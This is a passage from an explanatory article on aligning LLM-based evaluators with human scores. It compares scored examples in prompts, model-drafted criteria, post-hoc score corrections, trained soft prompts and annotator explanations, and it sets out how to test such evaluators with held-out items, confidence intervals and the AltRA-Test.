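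The held-out items need the same correction. If a user corrects the examples but tests against the old scores, the improved evaluator will look worse, as the one that ignores length does in the table.

Written criteria can serve as a check even if the user wants to keep them out of the prompt. The user can run a second evaluator with criteria and no examples, then read the texts where the two evaluators disagree most. If the evaluator with examples gives higher scores than the other mainly to long texts, the examples have probably taught it to reward length. The annotators could also rescore a few texts with the criteria in front of them, which would show whether they stand by their earlier scores.

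This check cannot find a bias that both evaluators get from the underlying model. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 90 student answers about programming. Three researchers and a language model then scored the feedback on five written criteria, such as whether it identified a flaw without giving away the solution. Both the researchers and the model rated o1's feedback higher on average than the assistants', but the model favored its own feedback despite the written criteria, scoring it higher than the researchers did.

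### When the annotator's taste is the target

Much of this is arguably not bias. If an editor likes long, confident prose and wants an evaluator to pick out drafts the editor will enjoy, the evaluator should learn to add half a point per 100 words. Removing that effect would make its predictions worse, and testing it against the same editor's scores would be right.

The objection is correct for questions of taste. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to base their overall scores on whatever criteria they considered important. If those annotators liked assertive responses, their scores accurately reflected that preference. But in the same study, the researchers also asked whether a response was factually incorrect, and told annotators to look up the facts. An annotator who missed a false claim because it sounded confident was wrong and would presumably want to correct the score after learning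 the truth, so an evaluator that reproduces the mistake isn't reflecting a matter of taste.

Toxicity is harder to classify. If a researcher wants to predict how different groups will react to a post, each group's ratings are the right target for a separate evaluator. But a platform that removes posts needs a single rule for everyone. If its examples come from annotators who find African American English offensive, it will remove harmless posts by people who write in that dialect, even though they had no part in setting the standard.

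Reproducing a taste also requires deciding whose taste to reproduce. In the story comparisons, the seven students chose the reasoning models' stories between 37% and 80% of the time, depending on the student. An evaluator that chooses those stories in 98% of pairs doesn't match any of the students.

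## Other uses of the same human labels

Someone with 100 human-scored summaries can put four in a prompt and use the rest in other ways. They can have a model draft criteria from the scores, fit a formula to the scores to correct the evaluator's grades, or, with enough scores, train part of the prompt. If the annotators explained their scores, the explanations can also go into the prompt.

| Use of the labels | Human labels in the main experiment | What a reader can inspect |
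|---|---|---|
| Scored examples (ICE) | 4 | The examples and their scores |
| Drafting criteria | 8 to 12 per draft, plus more to choose between drafts | The criteria |
| Correcting the scores | 100 | A formula or a small table |
| Training a prompt | 9,615 | Lists of numbers with no readable meaning |
| Adding explanations | At least two annotators for every case | The labels and explanations |

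### Drafting criteria

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, had GPT-4 work out the criteria behind a set of human scores. Their method, AutoCalibrate, has four steps:

1. Show GPT-4 a few randomly chosen texts with their human scores, name the aspect, and ask for the criteria that would explain the scores. Repeat this with other random sets of various sizes, at a high temperature, to get a varied pool of drafts.
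2. Grade the human-scored texts with each draft and keep the drafts whose grades correlate best with the human scores.
3. For each remaining draft, show GPT-4 some texts on which the grades and the human scores were far apart. GPT-4 then edits the draft, for example by rewording it or adding a rule.
4. Test the edited drafts in the same way and keep the best one.

The finished prompt contains the criteria but none of the scored texts. Liu and colleagues compared it with the same prompt with the criteria removed but the aspect still named. The table shows average Spearman correlations with human scores.

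| Texts | No criteria | AutoCalibrate |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.578 | 0.638 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| Sentences written from data (SFRES, SFHOT) | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | 0.643 | 0.703 |

The gains are modest but appear on every dataset. Liu and colleagues also tested the method without the editing step on all these datasets except SummEval. The average correlation over ten combinations of dataset and aspect was 0.50 without criteria, 0.53 with unedited drafts and 0.55 with the full method, so about two thirds of the improvement came from drafting and selecting criteria.

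They found that 8 to 12 scored texts in a single drafting prompt were enough for a good draft of the criteria on every task, but choosing between drafts takes more labels. With 20 labels, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.17, while the drafts may differ by only 0.03. Some of this error cancels because every draft is tested on the same texts, but a person with a dozen labels could draft criteria and still have little idea which draft was best.

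The advantage of written criteria over scored examples is that people can read them. In one case, GPT-4 drafted criteria for the fluency of news summaries and, after seeing its errors, added that a summary should have the right genre and format, "not writing a summary as a list of bullet points". The Spearman correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.64. A reader might object that bullet points have nothing to do with fluency, or might learn that these annotators disliked them. A draft based on the manhole summary's 2.0 would have to specify how much a false sentence lowers the score. The annotators could then say whether they agree with the criteria, which until then are only the model's guess at their standard.

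Liu and colleagues did not test the alternative of putting the same human-scored texts directly into the evaluation prompt. Their results therefore show that drafted criteria are better than none, but not that they are better than scored examples.

Newer methods often start from pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes several, including one from 2025 that infers a general set of criteria from a small sample of preferences. It warns that the criteria can reflect accidental features of the preferred answers. For instance, if people happened to prefer the longer answer in most pairs, the model may draft a criterion that rewards thoroughness. People can see that criterion when they read the list, but they could easily miss the same accident in a prompt of scored examples.

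A model can also write criteria without any human labels, but the results are less reliable. In *RubricBench* (2026), evaluators did consistently worse with criteria that models wrote from the task alone than with criteria that people wrote, and giving the models more computation did not close the gap. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the annotation guidelines of three datasets without seeing any human scores. Five evaluators then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. The clearer guidelines evidently helped the evaluators settle on one interpretation, though not necessarily the annotators'.

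*CalibratedRubric* (2026) got a more encouraging result by keeping only the criteria on which several evaluators usually gave the same verdict, again without human labels. Agreement with human verdicts on one dataset rose from 0.604 to 0.743, though some of that gain may come from discarding the criteria that are hardest to judge. The evaluators also still gave more positive verdicts than people did (56% to 63%, compared with 47%). Correcting that kind of difference takes at least some human labels.

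### Correcting the scores afterwards

The simplest correction leaves the prompt alone. The evaluator grades as usual, and a formula then adjusts each grade. Suppose an evaluator and a group of people have scored the same five texts from 1 to 10:

| Text | Evaluator | People | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2.4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5.0 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6.3 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 7.6 |

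The corrected scores come from the straight line that best fits the human scores. Its slope is the sum of the products of the two scores' deviations from their averages, divided by the sum of the evaluator's squared deviations, or 13/10 = 1.3. The averages are 7 and 5, so the intercept is 5 − 1.3 × 7 = −4.1, and the formula is

corrected score = 1.3 × evaluator's score − 4.1

The bias falls from 2 points to zero, and the mean absolute error falls from 2.0 to 0.68. But Spearman's correlation is 0.9 both before and after. People preferred B to C, the evaluator preferred C to B, and it still does after the correction. If one text's grade is higher than another's by d, its corrected score is higher by the slope times d. With a positive slope, the difference keeps its sign whatever the intercept, so a linear correction can change the level of the scores but never the ranking. (A negative slope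 would reverse the ranking, and rounding the results can create ties.)

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, found this pattern when they compared 17 correction methods on five datasets, with evaluators including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Fourteen methods significantly improved on the raw scores, but the median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction.

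The best method overall matches percentiles. If 30% of the evaluator's grades are 3 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 2 or lower, a 3 becomes a 2. This reduced the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Every method did badly on one dataset, BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own criteria. A single correction assumes that the evaluator's 4 means the same thing on every task, which is much less likely when the criteria differ.

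#### A table instead of a line

A somewhat different linear method comes from van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. They treat the scores as separate categories rather than as points on a scale. Each grade becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of that grade, and so does each human score. With the evaluator's lists as the rows of a matrix Z and the human lists as the rows of Y, they fit

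W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

Here, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. Because each row of Z contains a single 1, W is a table showing how often people gave each score when the evaluator gave a particular grade. Suppose the evaluator gave a 4 to 40 of the labeled texts, and people scored those texts 5 in 22 cases, 4 in 12 and 3 in 6. The row of W for a 4 contains 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 for those scores. The method picks the largest entry, so it changes every 4 from the evaluator to a 5.

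Unlike a line with a positive slope, this table can change the ranking. If it turns another grade into a 5 and leaves the evaluator's 5s alone, the two grades merge. If people mostly gave a 4 where the evaluator gave a 3 and a 3 where it gave a 4, the table swaps them. A similar correction in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s on one summarization dataset, which lowered Kendall's correlation with the human scores from 0.62 to 0.54.

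Van den Burg and colleagues fitted their table on up to 100 labels per task and tested it on up to 300 other items, using three language models and 29 tasks. They report that the share of exact matches with human labels rose by an average of 142%. Two tasks, SummEval's fluency scores and one medical task, account for most of this figure. Without them, the average increase for Claude 3 Sonnet would fall from 117% to about 14%.

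On SummEval's fluency scores, the three models matched people 3% to 5% of the time before the correction and about 80% after it. The similar results across models suggest that the table changed nearly every grade to the most common human score. An evaluator corrected this way matches people most of the time but can no longer identify disfluent summaries, such as the one containing "caught on camera camera camera".

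In the medical task, the models labeled many questions "non-serious" that a nurse had labeled "not medical". The table replaced "non-serious" with "not medical", and agreement rose from 6–11% to 68–80%. One or two labeled examples per category were enough for most of this gain. This is a sensible correction when models consistently misapply a label, but it also mislabels any questions that really were medical but not serious.

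In the same experiment, Van den Burg and colleagues added one scored example for each human label to prompts that already contained the task's instructions. On average, agreement rose by 0.8% for Claude and 1.1% for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4% for Llama. So correcting the scores worked much better than showing examples, at least when measured by exact matches, a measure that favors evaluators that give the most common score.

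#### How many labels a correction needs

A correction needs more labels than a prompt does. If the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimate of its average bias from n labels has a standard error of 1/√n points, which is half a point with four labels and a tenth of a point with 100. Subasic and colleagues found that corrections fitted on the first 100 labels typically had an error 9% above the lowest error reached with any number of labels. With 200 labels, the gap fell to 5% or 6%.

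More flexible formulas need larger samples. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a linear correction with a neural network that can fit curves. With 100 labels, the linear correction reproduced the human score distribution about twice as well. With 1,500 labels, the network was better on every measure because the evaluator's errors followed a curve.

Isotonic regression lies between the two. It fits any pattern of steps that never goes down, so it can merge neighboring grades but not swap them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it with about 300 expert scores to correct three evaluators that had been too strict. The correction raised their scores toward the maximum of 5, which shrank the differences between the diagnostic systems.

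### When the ranking is wrong

Correcting an evaluator's average score does not make its individual grades accurate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used isotonic regression to bring evaluators' scores into line with workers' ratings of AI output in their occupations. This reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 points, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of that variation must be disagreement between the workers, which no evaluator could predict from the text. Still, such an evaluator is suitable for estimating a whole system's average score but not for grading a single answer.

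Scored examples, unlike a linear correction, can change which texts the evaluator prefers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The evaluator was sarvam-m, a 24-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human ratings, and its prompt contained criteria. With human-rated examples in the prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.184 with human scores. A linear correction of the fine-tuned model's scores never reached this correlation, and with fewer than about 40 labels its effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

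The linear correction could hardly have won this comparison, because Mukherjee and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which does not change when scores are rescaled along a line with a positive slope. The correlation they reported could change only because they pooled several aspects or because a small sample sometimes produced a negative slope. The useful finding is that the examples improved a correlation that such rescaling does not affect. Even so, 0.184 is very low, and they tested this on only one model.

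#### Asking the evaluator more questions

The correction can also use more information. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) predicted how satisfied a person would be with a conversation about computer support, on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered a question about overall satisfaction and eight narrower ones, for instance about conciseness and whether the citations were suitable. A small neural network then turned the probabilities of GPT-3.5's answers into a prediction for each annotator. The network learned from 741 sets of human answers to the same nine questions, so the "741 ratings" contain more than 6,000 individual labels.

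| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Root-mean-square error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own answer | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same answer, corrected for each annotator | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Nine answers, combined and corrected for each annotator | 0.422 | 0.350 |

(These results are for 223 real conversations. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count most.)

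Correcting the single answer was barely better than always predicting the average score, which gives an error of 0.82. The correction alone could only reinterpret one vague answer. The eight extra questions added information about the conversation and brought a much larger improvement. In a pilot, Hashemi and colleagues also tried adding examples to the prompt and found no significant improvement.

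The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the reported correlation and error look inconsistent. On the synthetic conversations used for training and cross-validation, the method had a correlation of 0.401 and an error of 0.396. If always predicting the average gives an error of 0.82, predictions with a correlation of 0.401 cannot have an error below about 0.75. Both figures could be right if the correlations were calculated separately for each annotator and then averaged, and if much of the gain came from learning how high each annotator usually scores. That would fit the finding that removing the annotator-specific part of the network raised the error on real conversations from 0.422 to 0.601.

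A checklist makes the extra questions easier to audit. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model converts a human-written rubric into a fixed checklist. The evaluator marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence. If the evidence is a quotation, a program checks that it appears in the text. A formula fitted on 200 human scores then converts the marks into a grade. On one set of school essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.71 with this method and 0.44 when it gave a single grade from the original rubric.

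That comparison favors the checklist, since the single grade wasn't corrected using the 200 labels. But a student who gets a low grade can see which items were missing and dispute them. The final formula is harder to question because it includes squares and products of the marks.

### Training a prompt

With thousands of labels, one can train a prompt instead of writing it. A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. In soft prompt tuning, a program adds a few lists at the beginning and adjusts their numbers until the model's scores match the human scores, while the model's weights stay fixed. The trained lists, called virtual tokens, generally don't correspond to any words.

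In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used this method to grade shopping chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. For each aspect and model, they trained 32 virtual tokens on 9,615 replies, with the average of three annotators' scores as the target, and tested them on 1,941 other replies.

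When a short rubric accompanied the virtual tokens, agreement with people improved for all four models on all three aspects. Qwen 3.5 9B, a fairly small open model, did better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra with the same rubric. However, some of the starting points were very low. Llama 3.1 8B started with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.539 on toxicity, partly because it used the scale backwards. Reversing its scores alone raised alpha to 0.391.

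Written instructions could fix much of this without any labels. On toxicity, replacing the short rubric with the annotators' full guideline raised Qwen 9B's alpha from −0.398 to 0.757 and Llama 8B's from −0.539 to 0.644. The trained prompts did better, but someone who has the original guideline should try it before collecting 9,615 scores.

Janusko and colleagues then removed the rubric. The prompt contained only the virtual tokens, the conversation and, for bias and personalization, a profile of the customer. It did not name the aspect or mention a scale, so the researchers took the most probable digit from 1 to 5 as the score. Qwen 9B's agreement with people rose slightly, by 0.03 to 0.08 in alpha. Llama 8B's agreement fell on every aspect, and its alpha for toxicity dropped from 0.752 to 0.583.

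Qwen's gains may be small because its score was read differently. Even so, the result shows that at least one model can learn from human scores to apply a standard that the prompt never names or describes, whereas ICE's prompt always named the aspect. But this experiment used about 2,400 times as many scores as ICE, which used four, so it provides little evidence about what a handful can do.

It is also unclear what the virtual tokens learned. They may encode which quality to grade, which end of the scale is good, or where these annotators drew the line between a 3 and a 4. Janusko and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these possibilities. The toxicity prompts with a rubric also improved agreement on ToxiGen, a dataset of isolated statements instead of shopping conversations, so they had learned more than how often each score occurs in the training data.

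People cannot find mistakes in a trained prompt by reading it, though they can test it on new texts. If the annotators gave lower scores to replies in a certain dialect, the virtual tokens might encode that habit with no visible sign. Training also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out services that accept only text.

### Adding the annotators' explanations

Annotators can often supply more than a score. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) studies AI agents that write messages for a user after reading the user's emails, calendar and other files. Annotators read two messages, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better message, and explained these judgments. The dataset has 1,350 pairs of messages and 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

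To test whether the annotations help an evaluator, the researchers themselves carefully labeled 60 messages from 30 of the pairs. Four recent models from Google and OpenAI then judged the messages with different amounts of human input. The table shows the models' average agreement with the researchers' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Human input in the prompt | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
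| None | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other message in the pair | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| *No evaluator: the annotators' majority label* | 0.62 | 0.39 |

In the third row, the prompt contained people's verdicts on the same message the evaluator was judging, so better agreement is unsurprising. The second row is closer to ordinary use, because the evaluator saw only how people had judged a different message written for the same situation. Agreement still rose by 0.09 on leaks and 0.08 on omissions. These averages are rough because they come from only 60 messages. On omissions, two of the four models agreed slightly less with the researchers than they had without annotations.

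This resembles the Specialist method for translation, where the examples were also outputs for the same source. An annotator who writes that a colleague should not learn about a medical appointment has given a criterion that applies to any other message the agent might write in that situation. The criterion is probably of little use for judging how much of a bank statement to share with an accountant. The method therefore needs new annotations for every situation, and the training set has two to six annotators for each.

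Tamber and colleagues did not show the models the labels without the explanations, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. PERSONAJUDGE did test labels alone, and adding annotators' reasons brought a small further gain. Tamber and colleagues also found that the annotations made the four models agree more with each other on new messages, with kappa rising from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks. Any shared guidance, even if mistaken, could have that effect, so the comparison with the researchers' own labels is better evidence.

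### Instructions and examples on the same task

To choose between writing criteria and showing examples, one would like to see both on the same task. *UDHRBench* comes close. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about human rights, such as whether the state may accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. Two experts labeled the answers according to whether they were aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four models then tried to reproduce the labels with three prompts:

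- Minimal instructions told the model to act as an expert on the Declaration and judge whether the answer was aligned with it.
- Detailed instructions added principles such as dignity and non-discrimination.
- The last prompt combined the detailed instructions with four labeled answers, two aligned and two misaligned. One of each was a borderline case.

Each cell below shows the share of answers that the evaluator called misaligned, followed by its weighted F1 score.

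| Evaluator | Experts' share | Minimal instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 37.3% / 0.888 | 36.9% / 0.890 | 35.3% / 0.898 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.7% | 33.8% / 0.877 | 32.6% / 0.883 | 30.9% / 0.895 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.7% | 28.6% / 0.877 | 30.5% / 0.885 | 29.1% / 0.881 |
| Fanar | about 19% | 6.7% / 0.836 | 5.6% / 0.816 | 10.6% / 0.862 |

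(Fanar, a Qatari model, refused to judge many answers, so its results cover fewer of them and the experts' share differs.)

Neither the principles nor the examples made much difference for three of the models. The Declaration is famous, so "misaligned with the Declaration" may work like a familiar aspect name. Fanar gained the most from the examples, which reduced the share of misaligned answers it missed from about three quarters to 55%.

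Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly changed how strict the evaluators were. The error counts support this. With the examples, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok all raised fewer false alarms and missed more misaligned answers, while Fanar did the opposite. The evaluators' treatment of 711 borderline answers, which are not in the table, shifted in the same directions.

The examples made GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok more lenient, which was not always an improvement. GPT-4o-mini had been too strict and moved closer to the share of answers the experts found misaligned, but Gemini had already matched that share almost exactly and Grok had already been too lenient. Four examples, two with each label, contain no information about how often the experts found an answer misaligned. If strictness is the only problem, a correction fitted to a larger sample fixes it more directly. The experiment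 did not test a prompt with examples but no instructions, so it shows what examples add to criteria but not whether they can replace them.

### When to use examples alone

Nobody seems to have compared all of these methods using the same small set of labels, so any advice on choosing between them rests on separate experiments with different models and measures.

Using examples alone makes most sense when a person has perhaps 5 to 30 scores, no surviving guidelines, and texts of a kind the model already understands. With so few labels, a fitted correction is unreliable and there is no good way to choose between drafts of criteria. The person can still ask a model to draft criteria from the examples and read the draft as a hypothesis about the scores, without putting it in the prompt.

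Examples are also a good choice when the evaluator is meant to match a particular person's judgment and that person has scored other outputs for the same source, as with the translations. General criteria cannot convey that person's view of a particular sentence.

If the evaluator ranks texts well but scores them too harshly or too generously, correcting its scores is usually better than adding examples. The correction does not lengthen the prompt or depend on the order of the examples, and its exact effect on each grade is visible.

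A rule that someone can state belongs in the prompt. "Deduct three points for any false statement" takes one line, while a model might need many examples to distinguish that rule from other possible rules. In the comparison on research questions, the evaluator given only examples failed on an aspect where a different evaluator, given criteria and evaluation steps, did fairly well. Criteria are also preferable when a grade affects someone who may want to challenge it.

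With thousands of labels and an open model, training a prompt or fine-tuning the model will likely reproduce the annotators' scores more closely than any handful of examples. But that is a lot of work for a standard that may soon change.

Many users will do best by putting some labels in the prompt and using others to fit a correction. Van den Burg and colleagues found that their correction still greatly increased exact matches with human scores when the prompt already contained scored examples. The two uses should have separate labels, since an evaluator that has a text's human score in its prompt will probably make a smaller error on that text than on a new one. For example, a person with 100 labels could put four in the prompt, fit a simple correction on 50 others and test on the remaining 46. The correction applies only to that prompt, so after any change to the examples, the person has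 to rerun the evaluator on the 50 texts and refit the correction.

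## Testing whether the evaluator can stand in for people

The 46 labels left for testing are not many for checking either whether the scored examples helped or whether the evaluator's scores could replace a person's.

### Dividing the labels

The user can't test on the texts in the prompt, because the evaluator has seen their scores. Texts used to choose between prompts shouldn't be reused for testing either, though this is easier to forget. Suppose someone tries ten prompts on the same 60 texts, and each prompt's true correlation with the human scores is 0.5. The measured correlations will differ by chance. If these chance errors were independent, the highest of the ten would typically be about 0.64. The real inflation is smaller, because all ten prompts share the same texts. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that systems built on language-model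 evaluators rarely separate the data for adjusting the evaluator from the data for testing it.

*CALICO* (2026) describes a system that learns an annotator's labeling rules, and its data split is a good model to follow. It uses 15% of each annotator's labels as training examples, 42% to choose between versions of the prompt, and 43% as the test set. The researchers score the test set once, after they finish adjusting the prompt, and repeat the main experiments with three different random splits.

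The split should also resemble how people will use the evaluator. Jain and colleagues kept all summaries of a test article out of ICE's prompt, which makes sense if users will grade summaries of new articles. The Specialist method put translations of the same source in the prompt, which is fair because its users will also have such translations. But no split of old texts can reveal a failure on new ones, such as the near-unanimous preference for reasoning models in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* Some held-out items should therefore come from the newest system the evaluator will grade.

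### What a small test can show

To get an approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r measured on n texts, one converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back to correlations. For a correlation of 0.5 on 60 texts, z is 0.549 and its limits are 0.290 and 0.809, so the interval runs from 0.28 to 0.67.

| Held-out items | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.5 |
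|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 46 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

(The formula is for Pearson's correlation and scores that roughly follow a bell curve. With rank correlations and many tied scores, it is only a guide.)

Arawjo considers an evaluator too poor to use if its squared correlation with human scores is below 0.2, and worth using from about 0.4. These limits correspond to correlations of 0.45 and 0.63. With 60 items, the interval around a measured correlation of 0.5 contains both limits, so the evaluator could be too poor to use or worth using. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

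Researchers seldom explain why they chose a particular number of test items, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which offers formulas for planning that number. In these formulas, the human scores are the quantity of interest and the model's scores are cheap extra measurements, so the number of human scores needed depends on how well the model predicts them.

### Baselines

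The most important comparison is between the prompt with the scored examples and the same prompt without them, on the same held-out items. A model may already grade well from just the name of the aspect being graded, so a user who skips this comparison can't tell whether the examples helped.

Another baseline always gives the most frequent human score. This matters most for measures like the share of exact matches. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 21 evaluators on MT-Bench, with 84.9% exact matches, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.511. Together, these figures imply that about 69% of verdicts would have matched by chance. If there were only two possible verdicts, and the evaluator gave each as often as the reference labels did, the more common one would make up about 81% of the labels. An evaluator that always returned that verdict would then be right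 81% of the time. (The paper attributes the high chance agreement to balanced labels, but balance lowers chance agreement.)

If the evaluator is meant to match a particular person, a third baseline is the same prompt with examples scored by other people, as in the tests of the Specialist method and PERSONAJUDGE.

### Several draws of examples

Results also vary by chance with the choice of examples. For the one-example prompts of Ahmad and colleagues, the 95% interval for the average change in the acceptance rate on NExT-QA runs from about −3 to +14 points. On MSVD-QA, the rate fell by 3.4 points on average. The change was in the opposite direction from the average in one of the five draws of examples on NExT-QA and two of the five on MSVD-QA, so a researcher who tried only one draw could easily have reported the wrong sign.

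Results were steadier with four examples. On NExT-QA, four of the five sets gave acceptance rates within 4.2 points of each other. The exception was the set with mostly Yes verdicts. Larger sets apparently average out the quirks of single examples but don't correct for a skewed mix of verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four draws.

In PERSONAJUDGE, He and colleagues used a single random draw for each annotator and setting, and they acknowledge that this leaves some variation unmeasured. Their averages over 21 annotators are more reliable than the figures for any one annotator because they cover 21 different draws.

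Testing several draws is useful even to someone who will use only one fixed prompt, because it shows how much of that prompt's result may be luck. Picking the draw that does best on the test items would inflate the result again, as described above.

### The AltRA-Test

A correlation of 0.5 may be poor on a task where people nearly always agree but excellent on one where they rarely do. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the evaluator with a typical annotator. It replaces one person's score for each text with the evaluator's and checks whether the scores still agree about as well as before.

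*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an earlier method that leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the evaluator matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted person did. The evaluator passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. This method works only if the same people scored many of the same texts, which is often not true when crowd workers each score a few.

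The AltRA-Test needs at least three human scores per text but no record of who gave them. It has six steps:

1. Draw as many texts as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each text, draw three of its human scores at random. These form the human panel.
3. Form a mixed panel by replacing one of the three scores with the evaluator's.
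4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha over all the human panels (R_h) and over all the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Add a margin, ε, to the difference R_m − R_h.
6. Repeat this a few hundred times. The evaluator passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is

ε = c · (k_c / k) · (1 − R_h)

Here k is the number of scores in a panel, k_c is the panel size for which the researchers chose c, and 1 − R_h is the human disagreement. By default, c is 0.1 and both panel sizes are 3, so the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. On SummEval, the human panels had an alpha of 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.04, so the mixed panels must be reliably above 0.56. With guidelines and no examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro brought them to 0.64, which is comfortably enough. GPT-5.6 Terra brought them to 0.56, which is not enough because roughly half of the repetitions fall below zero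 at the limit.

The factor k_c/k is there because one replaced score matters less in a larger panel. The evaluator's score appears in two of the three pairs of scores in a panel of three, but in only 9 of the 45 pairs in a panel of ten.

The margin also has a simpler meaning. Let D_HH be the average disagreement between two people about the same text, D_EH the average disagreement between the evaluator and a person, and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. If the evaluator gives each score as often as people do, then

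R_m − R_h = (2/k) · (D_HH − D_EH) / Dₑ

Since 1 − R_h equals D_HH/Dₑ, the condition R_m − R_h + ε > 0 becomes

D_EH < (1 + c · k_c / 2) · D_HH = 1.15 · D_HH

So the evaluator can disagree with a typical person up to 15% more than two people disagree with each other and still pass, whatever the panel size. The test covers the level of the scores as well as their order, because an evaluator that ranks texts well but scores them all too harshly also disagrees more with people.

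Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 using simulated annotators and items whose correct labels they knew. With 200 items and four possible labels, evaluators that made fewer errors than the annotators passed 98% of the time, and those that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better evaluators passed 88% of the time. Tests with yes-or-no labels need more items, since better evaluators passed only 82% of the time with 200.

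CIFAR-10H, one of the real datasets, consists of pictures with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

A hundred texts with three scores each require 300 human scores, far more than most people who grade by example have. The test also needs scores from several people, so it doesn't suit an evaluator meant to match a single annotator. In that case, the annotator could score some of the texts again after a few weeks, and the user could compare the evaluator's errors with the annotator's own inconsistency.

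### Results with and without examples

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 300 items from each dataset. This gave 201 combinations of model and dataset, because not every model accepts every medium. Every prompt contained the task's definition and the annotation guidelines, and the few-shot prompt added five randomly chosen examples. The experiment therefore tests examples only as an addition to written instructions.

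| Prompt, always with definition and guidelines | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|
| No examples | 37.3% |
| Five examples | 35.3% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 35.3% |
| Majority vote of these three prompts | 41.3% |
| The best technique for each combination | 47.3% |

Adding examples barely changed the number of passes, which fell from 75 to 71. The resulting 47.3% pass rate is probably too high because each model had up to five attempts on the same items. The test's guarantee against false passes holds only if the model and prompt are chosen without using those items.

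Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. With examples, its pass rate rose from 65% to 80%, or from 13 datasets to 16. Of the 12 other models whose rates Omar and colleagues list by prompt, seven had the same pass rate either way, and five did worse with examples. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Luna, dropped from 41% to 29%.

Judging by the agreement figures, Gemini's three additional passes were on conversational safety (DICES-350), prompt quality (10k-Prompts) and synthetic speech quality (SOMOS). The SOMOS pass means little because the human panels had an alpha of only 0.05. Two more datasets out of 20 is a small gain, and with so many models, one model could have improved by luck.

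Pass rates also hide large changes in agreement. The table shows the mixed panels' alpha without examples and with five.

| Task | Human panel | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of loneliness in a text | 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.69 | 0.32 → 0.59 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Quality of prompts (10k-Prompts) | 0.37 | 0.31 → 0.44 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
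| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.31 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.27 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.19 |

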